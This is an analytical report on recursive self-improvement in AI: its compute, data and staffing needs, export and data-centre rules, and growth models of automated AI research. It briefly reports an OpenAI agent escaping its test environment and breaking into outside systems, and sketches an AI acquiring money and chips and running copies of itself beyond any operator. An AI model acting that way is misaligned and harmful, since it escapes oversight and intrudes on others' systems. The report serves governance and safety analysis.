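# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it would need in compute and access, and whether it could happen outside governed data centres

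## What self-improvement means and what counts as a governed data centre

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, with each generation better at that research than the last. This research is the everyday work of an AI laboratory, which involves thinking of a change to how a model learns, coding it, testing it at small scale and, if it holds up, building it into the next large model. AI systems now do a good part of this work. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that several leading developers say AI writes most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

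Whether self-improvement could happen out of sight depends on the computing resources it needs. AI systems run on specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in large buildings called data centres. If self-improvement takes tens of thousands of these chips working together, whoever has authority over a fairly small number of data centres has some control over it. They would have much less control if a few hundred chips were enough, or if the work could move between scattered machines, and rules aimed at large data centres might then send the work elsewhere.

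### What the phrase covers

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it.

Usage has drifted a long way since. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) compares the wording of more than two dozen publications and finds that most of the terms appear only once. Under loose definitions, any use of AI that speeds up AI research counts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) define "AI R&D automation" this broadly in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and note that some observers find it about as remarkable as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.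 If this counts as self-improvement, it has been under way for years, and any AI researcher with a subscription to a commercial model takes part in it.

*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, one of the essay's two authors, has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds while people stay in charge.

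Economists tend to care more about whether progress speeds up than about who does the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built their models on four narrower terms because they found that people used "recursive self-improvement" too inconsistently.

| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow. |
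| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those human researchers make. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

Automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still slow down, because good ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. Good did not address this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could also keep a fixed human staff and see progress accelerate, provided that a 1% gain in its algorithms raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%. The definition holds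 outside inputs fixed but does not require them to be small, so progress that accelerates on an unchanging stock of chips might still need the stock of a very large company.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, made a different distinction in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in late 2026, writing in a personal capacity. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for the next stretch of track. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball accepts the recent evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic but interprets it as weak recursion, because the measured gains were on well-specified tasks and he suspects that people specified them.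 He has an obvious professional stake in a calm interpretation, but the RAND paper's finding about research agendas is consistent with his view.

The distinction affects how easily self-improvement could be hidden. Weak recursion is, in Ball's words, "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal", and it also involves hundreds of researchers, with managers, investors and a payroll. Strong recursion could do without most of these people, and so without much of what makes a laboratory conspicuous, but it might still need the chips.

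Computer scientists sometimes use "weak" and "strong" differently. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adopts a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy in which a weak system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, while a strong one gets better at improving. Neither definition depends on whether humans are involved. Ball's distinction is more useful for questions of control because it depends on who directs the work.

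Much research under labels like "self-evolving AI" is more modest than any of this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) groups together models that revise their own answers, models that adapt the software around them while in use, models that train on data they generated, and models that conduct AI research. The more modest loops tend to stall. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains from self-revision level off within a few rounds, and that even the more ambitious systems rely on outside tests to determine whether a change helped. Of the four activities, conducting AI research is the one that could repeatedly produce a more capable successor, and it is by far the most expensive.

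### One turn of the loop

A cycle begins when an AI system reads the results of earlier experiments, proposes a change, such as a new way of mixing the training data, and writes the code to try it. These steps use inference compute, the operations used to run a finished model. Running a thousand copies of the system takes about a thousand times as much compute as running one.

Next, in a trial run, the code trains one small model with the change and another without it. This uses experimental compute, meaning operations that test an idea and do not directly produce a released model. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the promising changes go through several trials of increasing size. Running tests on the trial models also counts as experimental compute, but an AI system that grades the answers or interprets the scores is using inference compute again. Toner and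 colleagues report that laboratories already use language models as graders on a massive scale.

The changes that survive go into a large training run, which produces the next model and uses training compute. This step also takes labour. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research, including watching runs for trouble, restoring them when they go wrong and keeping large clusters of chips working. An AI laboratory without people would need AI systems that could do this work too.

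Finally, the new model does research, using inference compute, and the loop starts again with a more capable model at the first step. None of this requires a public release. According to Toner and colleagues, staff at the leading companies often use new models for their own research before outsiders see them, so a company could in principle repeat the loop several times without any visible sign outside the company.

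In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time one cycle of self-improvement takes the generation time. He shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. This condition is demanding because large training runs can last for months. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the condition is not met.

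Little is known about how a laboratory divides its computing among these steps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments taking the other 90%. On that estimate, an inspector who looked only for large training runs would have missed most of what OpenAI's research chips were doing that year. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on inference. They quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but without a starting figure, that share could still be small.

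### Measuring the inputs

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes 2 FLOP. Training a model takes so many of these operations that the size of a training run is written as a power of ten.

Chips differ in speed, so stocks of them need another unit. The H100-equivalent is the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same computing power as the stock. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training, or a little under 10^20 FLOP in a day at full speed. For scale, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold in a new American export rule works out at about 750 H100s. The threshold is also about 750 for Nvidia's later H200, which has more memory. The conversion counts only arithmetic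 speed and ignores memory and the links between chips, which both matter when many chips train one model.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method reaches the same level with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. They measured GPT-2's level by its error in predicting text, and they caution that a fuller account would look at practical abilities and at whether gains differ with model size. Their result is much stronger evidence about the compute needed to reproduce an old capability than about the compute needed to reach a new one.

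### How much governing there is

In this report, a data centre is governed if an authority knows who owns it and who its large users are, and can inspect it or order it to stop. As of late 2026, governments have parts of such a regime.

The most developed part concerns users. For some years companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than the threshold amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote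 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the duties also apply to operators outside the United States, whereas the department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules.

This change is substantial and very recent. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so it doesn't apply to an American laboratory running automated research for its own purposes, however much it runs.

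Less is known about where the chips are. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Powers to stop the work are mostly still proposed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would in an emergency let the US Commerce Secretary suspend even a developer's internal use of a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes another bill, which would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report yearly on their environmental impact but not on their users.

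Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much computing laboratories give to AI-directed experiments. Even an official who knew the address, owner and customer of every large site might still be unable to say whether people or AI systems were running the research inside.

### Outside whose reach?

"Outside governed data centres" can describe three different situations. In one, a developer evades the rules of its own country. It would already have the staff, the money and a leading model, but it would find it hard to keep the work secret, because the country's authorities have power over its premises and its employees could reveal it. It might split the work among smaller sites or rent computing abroad.

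A state, or a company under a state's protection, might not be subject to the rules at all. It would then have no need to hide its work from its own government, but it might lack enough good chips or access to a strong model. It could get a model by building one or by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Export controls and agreements between governments can affect such an actor, but domestic inspection cannot.

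An AI system might also act without an operator, obtaining money and chips for itself and running copies of itself on the chips. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that an agent can break into computers, but not that it could keep control of thousands of them for months of research.

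### Four views

There are roughly four positions on whether self-improvement could happen beyond an authority's reach. One is that it needs a leading laboratory's compute, because ideas are of little use until expensive experiments have tested them. Another, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the "software intelligence explosion" hypothesis, is that AI systems could become dramatically more capable through better software alone, and in the hypothesis's strongest form, they could do so on few chips. A third, from Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), is that what people call AI is a worldwide ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software, and no single state has authority over all of it. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others, argues instead that computing power is the input to govern, because authorities can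 detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because very few companies make the chips.

People can hold more than one of these views at once. Anthropic expects that compute and the discovery of new efficiencies would set the pace of fully automated research, which seems to make inspectors' work easier. But in the same essay it warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

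## The view that self-improvement needs a leading laboratory's compute

Some people think self-improvement needs a leading laboratory's compute because testing ideas takes so much of it. They expect compute to limit the pace of progress once AI systems supply the ideas. The amount that leading developers now use fits only in very large buildings.

Anthropic's essay of June 2026 gives this view some support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* highlights three limits named in the essay: chip manufacturing, electricity grid growth and the bandwidth between chips. Better software would not relieve these limits quickly. SK hynix and Micron, which make memory for AI chips, had already sold their output for the year, and grid connections take three to seven years. The newsletter writer technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds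 that training a leading model would take a lot of capital even if AI systems did most of the work, so a developer would still have to show that the spending pays off.

The companies' purchases are also evidence for this view. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, interprets the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in late October 2026 as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). About half of that falls due by the end of 2030. Managers would be unlikely to commit to so much capacity if they expected better software to make chips unimportant. But the contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, who want more computing than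 it can supply.

### What a leading laboratory uses

Public figures exist for most of a laboratory's resources, but they come from different companies and vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading developers use. It uses the developers' statements about electrical power where they exist, and otherwise financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. Anthropic's prospectus is the best guide to money and staff, and Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports the headcount from the amended version of 2 November. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives rough estimates for data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a growth rate for the AI agents that researchers use, and compares open and closed models.

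| Resource | Best public figure | Undisclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for all purposes | OpenAI: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) | Exact counts | Epoch AI |
| Chips for experiments | OpenAI: research and training together took about half of its compute in 2025 | Experiments alone, since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Inference for research | OpenAI: researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month | Share of research spending | Epoch AI |
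| Final training runs | OpenAI: about 10% of research compute in 2024 | Any later share | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Electricity | OpenAI: 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | Anthropic's total | Epoch AI |
| Data and training environments | AI companies: billions of dollars a year on outside suppliers | Each company's spending | Transformer |
| Model weights and code | Best open-weight model: six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities | The leading models' weights and training code | Epoch AI |
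| Staff | Anthropic: about 5,300 employees in September 2026 | How many do research | Financial Express |
| Money | Anthropic: $34.5 billion of operating expenses in nine months of 2026, with $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure | How the compute bill divides between training and research | CNN Chile |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Its 1.9 gigawatts would power roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all the AI computing in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

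Anthropic's figures are more recent but are in dollars. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that at least $5.93 billion of this (66%) went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how much of the $5.93 billion paid for experiments.

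The weights and the code have no public price, but they may be the hardest resources to replace. The weights are the trained parameters of the model that would act as the researcher, and the code includes the methods for training its successor. A project without them could start from an open-weight model. In October 2026, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Skill at cyber tasks is only a rough proxy for skill at research, so the disadvantage for self-improvement could be larger or smaller than that lag suggests.

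Automation would presumably save more on staff than on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A laboratory that replaced every researcher with AI would save that third, but it would spend some of the saving on inference and still have to pay the other two thirds.

### Where the research compute goes

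The evidence that final training runs use only a small share of research computing originally came from one company, OpenAI, where they took an estimated tenth in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the size of the final runs. They calculated the cost of each run by converting its operations into hours of chip time, using assumptions about how busy the chips were, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

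| Company | Research compute spending over a year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for Hailuo, its video model, and falls to about 12% without that estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that another group found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The pattern seems fairly robust, given how much these developers differ in size and business.

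People often call the remaining 90% or so "experiments", which is a little loose. It includes trial runs of various sizes, but also basic research, generating artificial training data, and training models the company never releases.

The percentages are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP could look different. During experiments, chips more often sit idle between runs or after a job fails, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Spending is arguably the better measure of how large a site has to be, because an idle chip still takes up space and is unavailable for other work.

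If these ratios hold for automated research, a laboratory that has to find a good recipe needs perhaps ten times as much computing as one that already has the recipe and only has to do one large run. Automated researchers would produce ideas with less effort, which could easily leave more ideas waiting to be tested. They might also choose their tests better and need fewer of them. Economists have not settled how far extra research labour can replace experiments.

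### Why small tests can mislead

Laboratories could run all their tests on small models if every method that helped a small model helped a large one equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is often true, but not of the most important advances. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of that gain.

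Their first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher removes one component and measures how much worse the system gets. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older alternatives. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error in predicting text. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates for better data and other advances they did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

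The group then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see how quickly each improved with more compute. They fitted both to the same equation:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent a, which gives the rate of improvement, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, a Transformer removes about 19% of its remaining avoidable error and an LSTM about 14%. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute on these exponents. In the group's own runs, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation to the size of models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer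 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 352. The estimated reduction from all the advances together was about 3,360-fold at that size.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study as showing gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, though the current version of the paper implies a frontier figure of about 2.1-fold. Even at the lower rate, frontier gains would compound to about 1,700-fold over ten years, compared with 58-fold at small scale. A developer who could only afford small runs would have missed most of the decade's progress.

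This affects the discovery of ideas as well as their use. A researcher who compared a Transformer with an LSTM in a single small test would have seen a useful improvement, but no sign that it would grow to hundreds of times at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, in which case a small laboratory would discard them.

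Conclusions drawn from small experiments can fail at larger scales. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing compute between making a model bigger and giving it more data. Later researchers found the rule was wrong, partly because the group had derived it from small models, and a better rule, known as Chinchilla, replaced it in 2022. The two rules perform similarly at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but Chinchilla does better at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023.

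The study is less decisive about small laboratories than it first appears, because the case for large facilities is stronger for confirming ideas than for finding them. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old model of Nvidia chip, so noticing that one design improves faster than another evidently takes little compute. Predicting how much the faster design will gain is much harder. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the curve to the study's result at 10^16 FLOP, gave estimates of the total gain ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would want a narrower range, and larger trials are the obvious way to get one.

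The analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and training models to reason at length before answering. Much recent progress has come from these methods, and their gains could depend on scale more or less than earlier gains did.

### Data may run short before chips

Some sceptics of rapid self-improvement think that data will be the scarcest input. Developers now train models on simulated tasks, called environments, that award points for good results. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, told Transformer that AI research also needs skills for which no adequate record exists, such as judging which experiment is worth running or keeping an enormous cluster of chips working. He thinks a model that learned more efficiently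 from data would not solve this, because nobody has yet produced the data.

Reed's example is the chipmaker TSMC. He suspects that even if every employee wore a camera and described what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings to begin with, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He says that his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, but there are only so many it can hire, and that building environments too quickly just produces "slop".

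Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought and one of the main proponents of a software-driven explosion, expects developers to overcome the limits on data. He argues that much more efficient learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that an AI system that discovered such a method could apply it to many skills at once. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they need. Cunningham and colleagues cite supporting research, according to which most algorithmic progress has helped models get more out of the same data.

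Self-improvement would have an advantage here because AI research produces its own data. A system that tests an idea by experiment finds out whether it worked. But each experiment uses compute, so progress in research skills might be limited by a shortage of chips instead of a shortage of data. Transformer mentions guesses that companies already use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

A data bottleneck would have mixed consequences for a hidden project. It is hard to hire thousands of experts or collect data from millions of users in secret, but data is much easier to copy than chips. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train its own models. Transformer reports that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on a stronger model's answers. A shortage of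 data could therefore slow the leading laboratory more than the project copying it, at least until the copier catches up.

### An example in chip-days

People who hold this view doubt that a small site could do the work, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the next model needs a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 40% of an H100's full speed. The run would then take 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days.

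| Chips | Time for one run |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years |
| 750 (about the threshold in the new US export rule) | 53 years |
| 16 | 2,500 years |

The training run is only part of the computing a laboratory has to do. If the run takes a tenth of the year's research compute, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, the total is about 145 million chip-days, or roughly 400,000 chips working all year. For comparison, Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had around 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025.

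The table is an illustration that combines figures from different companies, not an estimate of any one laboratory's needs. All its times would be longer if the chips ran at 15% to 35% of full speed, as Denain and Wu assume for most training by the Chinese companies, and shorter with better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for five years, 1,000 chips could match the original run in about five months, although the leading models would presumably be far ahead by then.

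### What laboratories spend and what would suffice

The main objection to this view is that these figures all show what laboratories spend, which may be much more than self-improvement needs. Leading developers are racing each other and have had little trouble raising money, so it makes sense for them to test many ideas at once and pay extra for speed. CNN Chile reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A patient project with no competitors might avoid much of this spending.

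Z.ai is the best example of a company that has stayed within months of the frontier, on at least one measure, with far less computing than OpenAI. It reported spending $216 million on research computing, about a twenty-third of what OpenAI spent. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, that would rent roughly 8,000 to 16,000 chips for a year. The figure covers mid-2024 to mid-2025 and leaves out the company's own hardware, so Z.ai may have used a good deal more computing to build GLM-5.3.

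However, Z.ai could learn from the leaders. The sources Denain and Wu list are published research, rumours, the outputs of other companies' models and the knowledge that something is possible. If such learning replaced most experiments, followers should use a larger share of their compute for final runs. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. Epoch AI concludes that copying has not been enough to eliminate the compute needed for experiments, and adds that rich laboratories copy poor ones too. A self-improving project that overtook the frontier would also have nobody ahead of it to copy.

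These figures still do not establish the minimum compute that self-improvement needs. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the methods they tested first appeared in papers with experiments only slightly larger than their own. Every laboratory in these figures also relied mainly on human researchers to decide what to test. A much better researcher might reach the same results with far fewer experiments, but no one has measured how many fewer.

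## The view that better software can sustain it on few chips

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that better researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. If AI systems did all of a laboratory's research, each improvement in their software would give the laboratory more or better researchers on the same hardware, who would then find the next improvement sooner. Progress could speed up for a time even if the laboratory never got another chip. "Software" here covers every way of improving AI other than adding compute: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the programs that surround a model while it works.

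Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, list software improvement as one of three feedback loops. The other two involve chip technology and chip production, so they depend on an industry that would be very hard to hide. The software loop is the only one that a single company or site could run by itself.

### Accelerating on a fixed stock of chips

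Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, quantify the argument by imagining an AI developer that has just automated all its research. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so the developer has 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power stays constant from then on, and it never pauses to check for safety or legal risk.

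Leaving out some scaling constants, their model is:

S′ = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

S is the level of software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. R is the research input, which combines labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). The third line completes the feedback loop by making labour proportional to S, because AI systems do the research. The exponent λ is below one because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way, and β is above zero because improvements get harder to find.

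Since C is fixed, R grows in proportion to S^α. Substituting this into the first line and dividing by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio λα/β is above one and slows down if it is below one. Davidson and Houlden call this ratio the returns to software research, or r. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles.

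To estimate r, they took a figure for image-recognition systems from Epoch AI and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image-recognition training) | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

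The final figure exceeds one by less than any of the adjustments, several of which involve a good deal of guesswork. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more critical in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where they say they think experts disagree so much because the existing estimates all rest on flawed data and models.

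The returns determine whether progress keeps accelerating after automation, but automation itself would also speed it up immediately. Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve about 8 times faster as soon as the AI researchers start work, with a range of 2 to 32. Overall, they estimate a 60% or so chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They assume that software has recently contributed half of all progress, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement at the recent pace.

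These results depend on how well extra labour can replace extra experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of compute for experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea.

### A fixed stock can still be a large one

The fixed stock of chips in this argument belongs to a leading AI developer, so someone could accept the argument and still doubt that a thousand chips would be enough.

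Davidson and Houlden's equations give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a site has the same software as the large developer but a thousandth of the chips. It can run only a thousandth as many AI researchers and experiments, so R is a thousandth as large. With their median value of 0.6 for λ, software would improve about 63 times more slowly. The ratio r would not change, because C does not appear in it.

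| | Large developer | Site with a thousandth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software | 11 days | 2 years |
| Ten doublings | a little over 3 months | 17 years |

These times assume the median values for the initial jump and for r, and ignore the limits to software, which would slow both sites. At both sites, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time of AI software at three months, so the small site would spend decades progressing more slowly than human researchers do now.

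The small site would also need to obtain the AI systems that do the research. For one of their estimates, Davidson and Houlden assume that training such a system takes 10^28 FLOP, which they call a toy assumption. At the speed assumed in the earlier chip-day example, 1,000 chips would take nearly 800 years to complete that training. The site could avoid the training by stealing the model or by downloading an open-weight model of the same quality, if one existed.

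Even then, there might be fewer improvements left to find. Davidson and Houlden suspect that researchers have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, so they reduce r from 3 to 1.7 for a developer whose hardware stops growing. A small site would presumably be even worse off, because it would be working at a scale where others have already spent years looking for improvements.

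The best case for the stronger claim is that software may still have room to become far more efficient. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could perform in about a month. They think even this is far from the limit, since people take in relatively little data and much of it is irrelevant to their work. If AI systems ever learned as efficiently as people, a few hundred chips might be enough to train a very capable researcher. But a large developer might well have to make the discoveries first, and a small site would then need to copy them. In that case, the software loop would start on a large stock of chips before it became possible on a small one.

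### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also assumes a fixed stock of chips but does not require AI to do all the research.

Progress accelerates if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. The threshold is 1% because growth is measured relative to the current level of efficiency, which is 1% higher after the gain.

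The 1% gain can affect new improvements in two ways. One is by making the next improvement easier or harder to find. Call the percentage change from this s, which is negative if the easy ideas are running out. The other is by making AI a better researcher, which happens in stages:

- A 1% rise in efficiency raises AI capability by c%.
- A 1% rise in capability raises research effort by e%. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments.
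- A 1% rise in research effort raises the rate of new improvements by b%.

The effects along this chain multiply, so the total effect has to satisfy:

s + b × e × c > 1

As long as s is below one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives:

b/(1 − s) × e × c > 1

The first factor, b/(1 − s), is the return to research. The second is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If any of them is close to zero, the other two would have to be very large to compensate.

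Without help from AI, s alone would have to exceed one. Studies of past software progress, including one by Eth and Davidson, estimate that it does not. Davidson and Houlden's condition, λα/β > 1, is the special case of the general one in which s = 1 − β, b = λ, e = α and c = 1.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues found usable estimates for two of the three factors. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and they assume research effort has too, because both staff and chips at leading laboratories have grown about that fast. The return to research is the ratio of these growth rates, so it is 1.

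They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 15 points. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as the same percentage increase in compute, a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points, which makes the third factor 6.5 on their scale.

The remaining factor must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product of all three factors to exceed one. A one-point rise in the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

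Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

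The 9% figure is probably too high. It comes from engineers' own impressions, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely an overestimate. It also concerns human labour, which is only one of the inputs to research.

The 15% figure is also less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes a lot depending on which one the formula uses. The table keeps their other values the same.

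| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Small training runs | 42% |
| 3-fold | The main training phase (the calibration's choice) | 15% |
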